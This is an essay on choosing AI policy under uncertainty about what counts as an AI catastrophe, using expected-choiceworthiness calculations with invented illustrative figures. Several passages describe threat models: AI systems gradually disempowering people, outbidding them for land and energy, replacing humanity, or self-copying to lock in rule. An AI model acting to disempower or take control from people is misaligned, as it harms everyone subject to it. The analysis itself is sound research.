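# Maximizing expected choiceworthiness when the definition of AI catastrophe is uncertain

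## Three definitions of AI catastrophe and the uncertainty between them

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness is a rule for choosing what to do when one is unsure which moral view is right. A person who follows it judges each option by every moral view she takes seriously and weights each judgement by her confidence in that view. Philosophers developed the rule for ethics in general, but it is relevant to preventing a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) because the people who want to prevent one disagree about what it would be. Some mean human extinction, others mean the permanent loss of human control over the world, and others mean a future that falls far short of what it could have been.

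The disagreement matters when a policy makes one of these outcomes less likely and another more likely. Some plans for governing AI would merge the Western efforts to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work) into one project. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the likely effects. A merger would probably reduce racing between Western developers, and racing makes it harder to invest in safety or to pause at a dangerous moment. It might also make the models harder for outsiders to steal, which would slow the spread of dangerous technologies. But a single project would hold far more power than any one of several competitors, and that raises the risk of a coup and a permanent dictatorship. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a small group with exclusive access to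 advanced AI would have unprecedented help with political strategy, propaganda and finding weak points in constitutional safeguards.

Forethought tentatively judges that centralizing is probably bad on balance, though it stresses that the effects are unclear, including the effect on the race with China. Suppose everyone agreed that the merger would make human extinction less likely and permanent rule by a few people more likely. Someone who counts only extinction as a catastrophe should then support the merger, while someone who thinks permanent subjection is just as bad would have to compare how much each risk changes. Further research on AI would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about the merger's effects.

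### Where the definitions come from

Most discussions of the subject use the term "existential risk". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) applies it to a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or else "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom sorted such outcomes into four kinds. A bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into what he calls posthumanity. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization gradually loses nearly everything of value. One possible shriek, in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals, is close to the dictatorship that worries Forethought. Bostrom wrote that whether this outcome is a shriek depends on the group's values, and he acknowledged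 that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the wording. On his new definition, an existential risk threatens either the "premature extinction" of the intelligent life that began on Earth or a drastic and lasting loss of its potential for "desirable future development". The word "premature" excludes extinction that comes only after humanity has realized a good part of its potential, and "desirable" makes the value judgement explicit. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks more briefly as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the most obvious way to destroy that potential, but Ord also counts an irreversible collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia.

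A post for the research group Convergence Analysis collects Ord's remarks on how much potential must be lost for an event to count as a catastrophe. He leaves the threshold vague but requires that the greater part be gone and very little remain. So if humanity could do far better than it does today, an event that merely kept it in its present state forever would qualify. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. Nobody suffers at the time, but the long-term result may be catastrophic.

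Even extinction, seemingly the simplest definition, needs some care. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) starts from the obvious definition, that an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species, and finds two faults in it. First, humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, and extinction after the longest possible run is not a catastrophe in any sense that matters to a decision. Second, the definition attaches too much importance to a biological species. Humans might evolve into a different species or be replaced by something, perhaps an AI, that is as intelligent and as capable of feeling as they are. From an impartial point of view, that need not be a disaster.

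Greaves therefore replaces the species with intelligent and sentient life, and her second definition of an existential catastrophe is the "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". This life can be on other planets, since descendants who flourished there would be no cause for grief, but it must originate on Earth, since an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for the loss. The change makes a large difference for AI, because if sentient machines replaced humanity, the human species would be extinct, but on the second definition there might have been no catastrophe.

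Greaves then argues that even the better definition leaves out cases that worry people just as much. A nuclear war might reduce the survivors to subsistence for good. A totalitarian regime with advanced technology might take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery. Bostrom's and Ord's wordings, which she regards as essentially equivalent, cover these cases through the word "potential". She concludes that "potential" should mean expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities, rather than the value of the best future that remains possible. Her counterexample to the latter reading is a world dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of falling. The best future is still possible, yet the takeover surely counts as a catastrophe. The example also shows that "permanent" in this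 field should be read as very unlikely to end, rather than certain never to end.

### Losing control without dying out

In an outcome between extinction and lost potential, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but no longer decide anything that matters. This outcome has received more attention in the past two years. The older view is that it might happen through a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower route that requires no plot by any AI system and no sudden jump in capability.

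Their argument is that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, for example through voting and consumer choice. A less visible reason is that these systems need people. Labour has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so an economy that neglected people would lose both its workers and its customers. Once AI can do the work better and more cheaply, that dependence ends. Firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that do not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to give its citizens a say. When people lose influence in one area, they also find it harder to keep in the others, because companies can use their new economic power to shape policy and public opinion. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios,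 describes the process as an effectively irreversible drift in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth through capital ownership or government payments, but their share of influence shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The paper treats permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe in its own right, and one that could plausibly lead to extinction.

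Rule by a small group is harder to classify, since some humans would still be in control. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes it as the political disempowerment of almost all humans. That description is right if "human control" means control by people in general, and a permanent dictatorship then belongs in the same category as permanent rule by AI. It does not belong there if control by any human is enough.

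### How the definitions nest

Each of these definitions goes with a moral view about what there is to lose. On the extinction view, the only catastrophe is that humanity dies out. On the disempowerment view, permanent loss of human control is as bad as extinction, even if people survive. On the potential view, any future that permanently falls far short of the best attainable one loses most of what matters. The list of catastrophes grows from one view to the next:

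| Outcome | Extinction view | Disempowerment view | Potential view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out early and leaves no worthy successor | catastrophe | catastrophe | catastrophe |
| People survive, but AI systems or a few rulers hold control for good | no | catastrophe | catastrophe |
| People keep control, but civilisation never gets far beyond its present state | no | no | catastrophe |
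| People keep control and come close to the best attainable future | no | no | no |

The nesting depends on two assumptions, and both can fail. The first is that extinction always destroys potential. Greaves's worthy successors are an exception, unless "humanity" includes them, as it does for Bostrom. The second is that permanent loss of control always leaves the future far below its best. Kulveit and colleagues think it would, even if living standards held up, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends. But an AI government could conceivably be so wise and kind that the future went better under it than under any human one. That would still be a catastrophe on the disempowerment view, but not on the potential view. The table does not include such cases.

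Where the definitions are nested, catastrophe under a broader definition is at least as likely as catastrophe under a narrower one, so the chance of losing most of humanity's potential is at least as high as the chance of extinction. This ordering doesn't carry over to confidence in the views themselves, because they are mutually exclusive. The extinction view holds that extinction is the *only* catastrophe, which contradicts the other two views. More confidence in one view therefore leaves less for the others.

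### Doubts about facts and doubts about value

How likely each outcome is and how bad it would be are separate questions, and a person can be unsure about either. The introductory essay *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* gives how likely a nuclear war is to cause human extinction as an example of the first kind of question, and whether the wellbeing of future generations matters morally as an example of the second.

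Disempowerment raises both factual and moral doubts. Whether AI systems would bid up the price of land and energy until people could no longer feed themselves is a question of fact. Economics, history and experience with AI all bear on it, even if nobody can answer it now. Suppose AI systems would not do this, and people live comfortably for as long as the Earth is habitable but never again have a say in anything important. Someone could know every detail of this future and still be unsure whether it is as bad as everyone dying.

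In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use a smaller example to isolate moral doubt in the same way, by supposing the facts are settled and checking whether any doubt remains. Alice has £20, which would buy her a meal out or pay for four bed nets that protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all of this, but she does not know what she ought to do because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

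How bad extinction would be is also uncertain because, as Greaves points out, it depends on disputed questions in ethics. If the goodness of a world is the sum of the wellbeing in it, early extinction is an enormous loss. This is less clear if what matters is how things go for particular people, since people who are never born do not exist to be deprived of anything. Anyone who gives very strong priority to preventing suffering is less likely to regard extinction as bad.

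The test does not always give a clear answer. Bostrom's examples of a failed future include one in which machines replace biological minds but lack consciousness. That world might be very rich and capable, but no one in it would be conscious. Someone may be unsure whether such a future is a catastrophe because she doesn't know whether the machines feel anything, which seems to be a question of fact. She may also be unsure whether a future needs feeling to be worth having, or whether knowledge and achievement would be enough, which is a question of value. Or she may be unable to separate the two questions, because she has no settled idea of what consciousness is and so cannot say what discovery would resolve her doubt. She then has to include the doubt either in the probability she assigns to a future without consciousness or in her confidence in a moral view, but not in both, since that would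 count it twice.

Bostrom also gives a reason why moral doubt should affect what one does. Suppose an event would reduce biodiversity and have no other significant consequences, and one is unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake. The event might be bad and could not be good, so there is reason to prefer that it not happen. The argument is persuasive in this case because no moral consideration favors the event. The merger of AGI projects is a harder case, since refusing it has a moral downside on one view and accepting it has a moral downside on another, so a decision requires some way to weigh the two. Bostrom thought it clear that one should take moral uncertainty into account, but left open exactly how.

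### The basic terms and an older debate

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). People can have credences in moral claims as well as factual ones, and MacAskill and colleagues stress that writing credences as numbers does not commit anyone to having precise ones. A moral view can be a complete theory of ethics, a partial one, or a single consideration that bears on the choice. The three views of AI catastrophe are partial, so a utilitarian and a believer in rights could both hold the disempowerment view. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to one moral view. It often comes in degrees, so an option can be slightly better than a second and much better than a third. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what matters and how much, rather than about the facts.

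Catholic theologians argued about acting under moral doubt long before any of these terms existed. MacAskill and colleagues name Bartolomé de Medina, who wrote in 1577, Blaise Pascal in 1657 and Alphonsus Liguori in 1755. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a seventeenth-century dispute between Jansenists, who held that one ought to avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, and Jesuits, who were more permissive. Some Jesuits allowed an act if the principle in its favour was at least as probable as the principle against it. On this account, the two sides differed over how probable a wrong has to be before one must avoid it. Much of the modern debate is also about how serious the wrong would be. Interest in the subject revived towards the end of the twentieth century, particularly in relation to the ethics of abortion,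 but it drew sustained attention only after Ted Lockhart published a book on it in 2000. Twenty years later, MacAskill and colleagues still found only one modern book and fewer than twenty modern articles that dealt with it at length.

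## From a definition to a value for every outcome

To compare policies by expected value, one lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability under the policy, and adds up the products. For a policy *a*, the expected value is

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*),

where the sum runs over the outcomes *o*. A definition of catastrophe does not supply the values V(*o*), because it only sorts outcomes into catastrophes and everything else. Someone who learns that extinction and permanent rule by AI both count as catastrophes still can't tell how much more of one risk she should accept in return for less of the other.

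Once every outcome has a value, the sum doesn't depend on which outcomes are called catastrophes. Greaves considers a definition on which an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, measured against what immediate and painless extinction would destroy. She leaves the fraction vague because the concept is vague, and thinks 90% and 50% would both be reasonable. Suppose two people agree that a certain dictatorship would destroy 60% of that value, but only one of them calls it an existential catastrophe, because her threshold is 50% and the other person's is 90%. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the future as expected today is 1, both give the dictatorship a value of 0.4, so they agree about every policy.

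The same goes for the requirement that a loss be permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all in unrelieved torment, after which the world returns to normal. This is an existential catastrophe only if the definition doesn't require permanence, but the torment lowers the expected value either way.

Other disagreements remain after everyone has written down numbers. If one person values a comfortable life under permanent AI rule at 1 and another values it at 0, they will disagree about policy even if they define "catastrophe" the same way. Greaves notes that people with different values may agree on which events are existential catastrophes and disagree on how bad those are, or the reverse. In a table of values, both disagreements appear as different numbers for the same outcome.

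If extinction has a value of 0 and a near-best future has a value of 1, then valuing a third outcome at 0.1 means being indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 10% chance of the near-best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Someone unsure what value to give an outcome can ask which gambles they would accept in its place.

### The moral views behind the numbers

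This and the following sections use an illustrative worked example. Its four outcomes match the rows of the earlier table of catastrophes, except that ordinary survival now covers every future in which people keep control but never come close to the best attainable future. The three views value the outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Extinction view | Disempowerment view | Potential view |
|---|---|---|---|
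| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Survival without control | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary survival in control | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Near-best future | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One way to arrive at the extinction view's numbers is to hold that value has an upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, describe a bounded form of utilitarianism on which the value of an outcome is f(Σ vᵢ), where vᵢ is the wellbeing of person i and f is an increasing function that levels off below a ceiling. If the ceiling is low, the value of any outcome with a large and comfortable population comes close to it, whoever governs. A person who cares above all that humanity continues to exist could also arrive at these numbers, by valuing every future in which it does equally, regardless of wellbeing.

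The disempowerment view fits a morality in which nothing else has value without self-government, so comfort cannot make up for losing it. A utilitarian might assign similar values because she expects all-powerful AI systems to keep few people alive or to treat them badly, but then her disagreement with the extinction view would be partly about facts.

The potential view is natural for total utilitarians, who measure the goodness of a world by the sum of wellbeing in it. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how large that sum could become. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars, and Bostrom supposes that an average star could sustain about 10¹⁰ biological humans, which makes 10²³ people. The argument works whether what matters is pleasure, noble character, close relationships or the appreciation of beauty, provided that a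 life doesn't count for less because many others exist or because it comes later.

By a simple head count, ten billion people who never left Earth would have about one ten-trillionth of the value of that future, so 0.1 is a generous figure for ordinary survival. Common intuition puts the value higher still. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people in a world without war, on an unspoiled Earth. They report that, by their own common-sense intuitions, they would not trade this future for a 0.1% chance of any other, however good, and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. That puts the common-sense utopia above 0.001, about a billion times its share of the head count. The potential view in the example is therefore moderate. Life in a future with a low number need not be bleak, since, as a comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with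 Fin Moorhouse* points out, a world with a minute fraction of the best possible value could still be wildly better than today's.

All three columns have extinction at the bottom, but some moral views do not put it there. On a person-affecting view, which counts only benefits and harms to particular people, Bostrom calculated in 2003 that sudden extinction would mean each of some six billion people losing an average of perhaps 40 years of life. That would be a huge disaster, comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. He added that if people alive today have even a 1% chance of surviving to enjoy a future among the stars, they might lose astronomically more through extinction. But they would also lose that future if it came too late. For a total utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage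 point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, while someone with a person-affecting view has to weigh safety against speed. To represent the person-affecting view, the table would have to separate a near-best future that arrives soon from one that arrives after everyone now alive has died.

On views that give great weight to suffering, some kinds of survival are worse than extinction. MacAskill and Assadi imagine the whole solar system filled with beings in excruciating pain. They observe that making this hell ten times larger plausibly makes it ten times worse, whereas making a utopia ten times larger does not seem to make it ten times better. If goodness is limited in this way and badness is not, even a probability of roughly one in 10²² that someone fills the reachable star systems with suffering would make human survival bad in expectation, because there are about 10²² of them.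 A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that such a future is likely, except where someone inflicts suffering as a threat, because he thinks people who can end their lives would not go on living in torment. His argument assumes that the victims would have that choice. Anyone with some credence in a view that gives great weight to suffering would need another column of negative numbers, which the example leaves out for simplicity.

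### Valuations with only zeros and ones

The extinction and disempowerment columns contain only zeros and ones, so the expected value of a policy under each equals its probability of avoiding catastrophe. A definition is enough to fill in these columns only because the person treats all catastrophes as equally bad and all other outcomes as equally good, which is a strong claim about value.

Taken literally, the columns have odd consequences. A person with the extinction column would choose comfortable captivity over a near-best future if the better future carried one extra chance in a billion of extinction. A person with the disempowerment column would give up a pleasant life under kindly AI rulers and accept near-certain extinction for any chance of humanity regaining control. Few people would go that far, so the columns are best read as the two ends of a range, with most opinions somewhere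 between them.

Yes-or-no thinking is nevertheless common in work on existential risk, largely because of Bostrom's Maxipok principle. It tells people who want to do good impartially to maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule is attractive because it requires only one probability and no judgement about how good the OK outcomes are. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected that the size of the future is a reason to improve humanity's long-term prospects in any way, not just by reducing existential risk.

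MacAskill and Assadi develop the objection with a case they call Strong World Government. Advanced bioweapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth. If the world's governments unite, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government would reduce moral and cultural diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. According to Maxipok, the governments should unite because that raises the probability of an OK outcome. If we count only this risk and set the value of the freer future at 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it.

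The case makes the extinction view hard to hold, because most people would regard a slightly worse civilisation for the rest of time as a loss. It does not refute someone who really holds that view, for whom a 5% drop in quality does not count as a loss and uniting is better.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

To say exactly when Maxipok goes wrong, MacAskill and Assadi split the benefit of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability that no existential catastrophe happens and K the expected value of the future if none does, with catastrophe itself at 0. Write P₀ and K₀ for a baseline in which one simply wastes the time or money at one's disposal, and P₁ and K₁ for the action. Then the gain in expected value is

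P₁K₁ − P₀K₀ = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

They call (P₁ − P₀)K₀ the existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. They call P₁(K₁ − K₀) the trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens. The world government has an existential impact of 0.01 × 100 = +1 and a trajectory impact of 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, for a total of −4.

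According to one precise version of Maxipok, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in existential impact in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future. Near-best might mean reaching 90% of the greatest possible impact, and close to near-best might mean 88%. If this version were true, one could safely ignore trajectory impact.

It would be true, given two further modest assumptions, if futures fell into two tight clusters. On this view, which MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, nearly all the probability lies on futures worth either close to nothing or a great deal, and no action can move an outcome outside the two clusters. The further assumptions are that people can change the total probability of the low cluster, and that differences in value within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the clusters. Bostrom had acknowledged that the concept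 of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in quality.

### The case for and against Dichotomy

Futures might cluster because civilisations converge. Any society good enough to reach 1% of the possible value might keep improving until it reached 90%. MacAskill and Assadi offer the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might discover what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear that they would change his mind.

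They also consider an economic argument for convergence, which holds that people soon tire of spending on themselves but not of spending on moral causes. In a sufficiently rich future, people with even a weak concern for the good would then devote almost all their resources to it. But some selfish wants don't run out. People may want to collect star systems or compete to be the richest. Moral wants can also be mistaken, so people might spend the money on endless temples to their god.

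A low ceiling on value would also produce clusters, since nearly every surviving civilisation would be close to it. But the ceiling would have to be low enough for most futures to reach and high enough that the world has not nearly reached it already. It also would not cluster the bad futures unless there were a floor as well. Bounded value also makes the right choice today depend on how much value exists elsewhere, for example in ancient societies or alien civilisations. If that total is very large, anything humanity adds is a small change, and value is almost linear over so small a range. Someone who accepts a ceiling should then act much like someone who does not, although she would care more about losses.

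MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about another defence, which they call the extremity of the best. It holds that the other positive uses a future civilisation is likely to make of its resources are worth, on average, less than a thousandth as much as near-best uses. The evidence from human experience is mixed, and it tells us little about beings that nobody has yet designed. In one survey, more than half the respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived light, sound and weight grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure behaves similarly.

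They think Dichotomy is false even if one of these defences is partly right, for two general reasons. One is that different groups may divide up the resources of space. If some groups put their share to the best use and others don't, the total value can be anywhere from zero to the maximum, depending on the shares. Giving people with better values a slightly larger share would improve the outcome without preventing a catastrophe.

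The other argument is from factual and moral uncertainty. Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling, or how much better the best uses are. Someone with some credence in both a two-peaked and a spread-out distribution of value should average them, and the average has plenty of probability in the middle. MacAskill and Assadi note that this argument could fail if the best futures would be far better were Dichotomy true, because that possibility could then dominate the average. Whether they would be depends on how one compares value across moral theories, and some methods do make the best futures far better if Dichotomy is true. But the same methods favour still more extreme theories, on which the best use is a hundred thousand or ten billion times better than ordinary ones. It would be unreasonable for one's credence to fall a hundredfold with each step to a more extreme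 theory, so the expected value grows without limit. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a reason to distrust the methods.

Maxipok could also be right for a reason unrelated to clusters, if the effects of everything except catastrophe fade over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would justify only the narrower aim of maximizing the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives. That aim would not support work on making AI safe, because an AI that replaced humanity would continue such a civilisation. They also reject the premise that all other effects fade. An AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against stored originals, and groups that settle distant stars might be able to defend them forever. They think values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to die out. They therefore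 propose a wider category of "grand challenges", events around which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

### Replies

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote the fullest reply to the paper. He objects that Maxipok is a heuristic, which cannot be true or false, and that the right question is how often it gives good advice compared with other simple rules. Bostrom presented it as a rule of thumb at best. The precise version of Maxipok is much stronger than the one Cotton-Barratt had broadly agreed with, and showing that better actions exist does not tell anyone how to find them. This is a fair defence of the rule for someone who lacks good estimates, but it gives no reason to follow Maxipok in a case like Strong World Government, where the estimates are given and the rule leads to the worse option.

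Cotton-Barratt also offers a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suggests that most changes that could become permanent and that lead away from the best outcomes would leave the future worth less than 10% of what it would otherwise have been, which would make them existential catastrophes. Much of his disagreement with MacAskill and Assadi is then about classification. For example, he counts work on better institutions as preventing catastrophe, while they would call it improving the trajectory. They still disagree about how many futures have intermediate value.

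An earlier post, *Beyond Maxipok*, shows that futures can cluster without making Maxipok sufficient. It describes great futures as all about equally good and far better than merely fine ones, because reaching them requires many correct decisions that nobody would get right by luck. So besides avoiding catastrophe, the world should aim to govern itself in a way that lets it reflect well enough to find its own mistakes. The post adds that nobody yet understands what this requires, and that committing to a particular version now would be premature.

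Two other commenters on *Against Maxipok* defend the principle. One argues that it is easier to coordinate around, since the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but are unlikely to agree on which values to make permanent. That is a reason to use the principle in diplomacy, but it doesn't affect what the outcomes are worth. The other argues that if space is divided among a vast number of groups, good and bad territories would average out, and most surviving futures would have about the same total value. The main thing would then be to survive until the division. This works if the groups' values vary independently, but a shared influence, such as AI systems they all inherit, would shift the average.

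### The illustrative example in full

The example compares doing nothing with three policies. Centralizing AI development reduces the risk of extinction but makes a permanent loss of control more likely. Distributing control does the opposite. Improving institutions and AI values leaves both risks unchanged but shifts probability from ordinary survival to a near-best future. The probabilities are invented and are the same under all three views, which differ only about value.

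| Policy | Extinction | Survival without control | Ordinary survival in control | Near-best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 5% | 10% | 65% | 20% |
| Centralize AI development | 2% | 18% | 65% | 15% |
| Distribute control | 6% | 5% | 67% | 22% |
| Improve institutions and AI values | 5% | 10% | 55% | 30% |

Let a certain near-best future be worth 100 points. On the potential view, no action is worth 0.1 × 65 + 1 × 20 = 26.5 points, and improving institutions and AI values is worth 0.1 × 55 + 1 × 30 = 35.5, a gain of 9. On the extinction view, only the probability of extinction counts, so no action is worth 95 points and centralizing 98. On the disempowerment view, one adds the last two columns of the table, which gives 85 for no action and 89 for distributing control. The gains over no action are:

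| Policy | Extinction view | Disempowerment view | Potential view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralize AI development | +3 | −5 | −5 |
| Distribute control | −1 | +4 | +2.2 |
| Improve institutions and AI values | 0 | 0 | +9 |

A different option is best under each view. Maxipok would not resolve this disagreement, because the best option under maxipok depends on what counts as an OK outcome. That option is centralizing if any survival is OK, distributing control if an OK outcome requires human control, and improving institutions and AI values if only a near-best future is OK.

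Which policy ranks first on the potential view hardly depends on the 0.1 assigned to ordinary survival, though that number looks arbitrary. If ordinary survival is worth *w*, improving institutions and AI values gains 10 − 10*w* points and distributing control gains 2 + 2*w*, so improving stays ahead until *w* reaches two thirds. The choice between centralizing and distributing control depends more on the value of survival without control. If that is worth *u*, and both outcomes with human control are worth 1, centralizing gains 8*u* − 5 points and distributing control gains 4 − 5*u*. The two are equal when *u* is about 0.69, so a person should distribute control if they think life without control is half as good as life with it, but centralize if they think it is three quarters as good.

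The decision-maker in the example is unsure which of the three columns is right. Her credence is 50% in the extinction view, 38% in the disempowerment view and 12% in the potential view. She has not yet established whether a point in one column is worth as much as a point in another.

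## The rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness

The decision-maker in the illustrative example has three columns of gains and losses and a credence in each view. The rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness combines them in the way that an ordinary expected value combines outcomes and probabilities. For an option *a*,

EC(*a*) = Σ C(*i*) × CWᵢ(*a*),

where the sum runs over the moral views *i*, C(*i*) is her credence in view *i*, and CWᵢ(*a*) is the choiceworthiness of *a* on that view. She should choose the option with the highest total.

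MacAskill and Ord (2018) point out in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* that the total makes sense only under two conditions, and they defend the rule only where both hold. The first is that each view, taken alone, must determine how large the difference between two options is compared with the difference between two others, as well as rank the options. For instance, a view might hold that centralizing is three times as far above doing nothing as doing nothing is above distributing control. The zero point can be arbitrary, as it is on a thermometer. Adding 10 to every option's value on one view raises all the totals equally, so gains over no action can stand in for the full values.

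The second condition is that we know how large differences on one view are relative to differences on another. Otherwise, the products in the sum have no common unit. The example was built to meet the first condition. For now, we also assume it meets the second, so a point is worth the same in all three columns.

### The illustrative example at face value

Each cell multiplies the credence in a view by the gain or loss on that view, and the last column adds up the row.

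| Policy | Extinction view (0.50) | Disempowerment view (0.38) | Potential view (0.12) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Centralize AI development | 0.50 × 3 = +1.5 | 0.38 × (−5) = −1.9 | 0.12 × (−5) = −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Distribute control | 0.50 × (−1) = −0.5 | 0.38 × 4 = +1.52 | 0.12 × 2.2 = +0.264 | +1.28 |
| Improve institutions and AI values | 0.50 × 0 = 0 | 0.38 × 0 = 0 | 0.12 × 9 = +1.08 | +1.08 |

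She should distribute control, even though that policy ranks last on the extinction view, in which she has the most credence. It loses only one point on that view but gains four on the disempowerment view.

Distributing control has only a narrow lead over improving institutions and AI values. If she moved two percentage points of credence from the disempowerment view to the potential view, distributing control would score 1.25 and improving institutions and AI values 1.26. Centralizing becomes the best policy only after a much larger change. Suppose she keeps 12% credence in the potential view and moves credence from the disempowerment view to the extinction view. Distributing control stays ahead until her credence in the extinction view reaches about 54%. Improving institutions and AI values then leads until that credence reaches 76%, above which centralizing is best.

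Few people know their credences to within two percentage points. MacAskill and colleagues think that someone with imprecise credences in moral views should do whatever is right for someone with imprecise probabilities about facts, and they leave open what that is. In the example, if her credence in the extinction view is 50% and her credence in the potential view is anywhere from 10% to 15%, centralizing always scores −1.0. Distributing control scores between 1.23 and 1.32, and improving institutions and AI values scores between 0.90 and 1.35. She can therefore reject centralizing and doing nothing, but she needs more than these scores to choose between the other two.

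### Facts and values in one sum

The gains in the table already include uncertainty about facts, because each is a difference between two expected values. The essay *Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain* gives the combined calculation. For each pair of an outcome and a moral view, the probability of the outcome given the action is multiplied by the outcome's choiceworthiness on that view and by the credence in that view. The sum of these products is the action's expected choiceworthiness.

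In the essay's example, Devon is choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry. He has 25% credence that the suffering of fish matters morally and 75% that it does not. If the fish curry causes harm worth −100 on the first view, and he values his enjoyment of it at 10 on both, it scores 0.25 × (−90) + 0.75 × 10 = −15. The tofu curry harms no fish and gives him 5 points of enjoyment, so it scores 5. When he allows that the fish curry has only an 80% chance of causing the harm, that the tofu curry has a 10% chance of causing it too, and that he may not enjoy either meal, the scores become −10.5 and 2.5. The rule favors the tofu curry in both cases, even though he thinks it three times as likely that fish suffering does not matter.

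The two averages can be taken in either order. The decision-maker in the illustrative example can average over the moral views first, which gives each outcome a single value: 0 for extinction, 50 for survival without control, 89.2 for ordinary survival in control and 100 for a near-best future. Distributing control is then worth 0.05 × 50 + 0.67 × 89.2 + 0.22 × 100 = 84.26 points, against 82.98 for no action, the same gain of 1.28. She should therefore act like someone who has no moral doubts and is sure that survival without control is half as good as a near-best future.

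### The argument from factual uncertainty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes maximizing expected utility as the orthodox response to uncertainty, but says it is unclear how, if at all, to extend it to uncertainty about morality. MacAskill and colleagues argue that where moral views are comparable, extending it requires no new principle. Their first premise is the orthodox view of factual uncertainty, that given probabilities for the ways the world might be, one should choose the option with the highest expected value.

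Their second premise is that the rule should not depend on the kind of proposition in doubt. Propositions differ, for example, in whether they are about biology and whether they can be known by reflection alone, but nobody uses a different decision rule for each kind. It would therefore be arbitrary to make an exception for moral propositions.

One might object that moral propositions are different because basic moral truths are necessary. A coin has some chance of landing heads, but utilitarianism is true either in every possible world or in none. MacAskill and colleagues reply with an example from mathematics. Whether the thousandth digit of π is a 7 is also a matter of necessity, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should have a credence of about 0.1 that it is. If she can win $1 when the digit is a 7, she should pay up to 10 cents for the bet, just as she would for a bet on a ten-sided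 die. Necessary propositions can therefore be weighed by credence, but this conflicts with standard probability theory, which assigns probability 1 to every necessary truth and so can't represent her doubt about π. MacAskill and colleagues leave it to others to revise the theory, and note that mathematics requires the revision whatever one thinks about ethics.

The most persuasive part of the argument is about people who do not know which kind of doubt they have. Suppose Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that it would be wrong to eat an animal that is a person in the moral sense, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she doubts that chickens have certain experiences, a question of fact, or that those experiences would make them persons, a question of value. If only factual doubt counted, the right choice might depend on which doubt she had,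 and it could be worth spending a great deal to find out. MacAskill and colleagues find this bizarre and conclude that the same rule should apply to both kinds of doubt.

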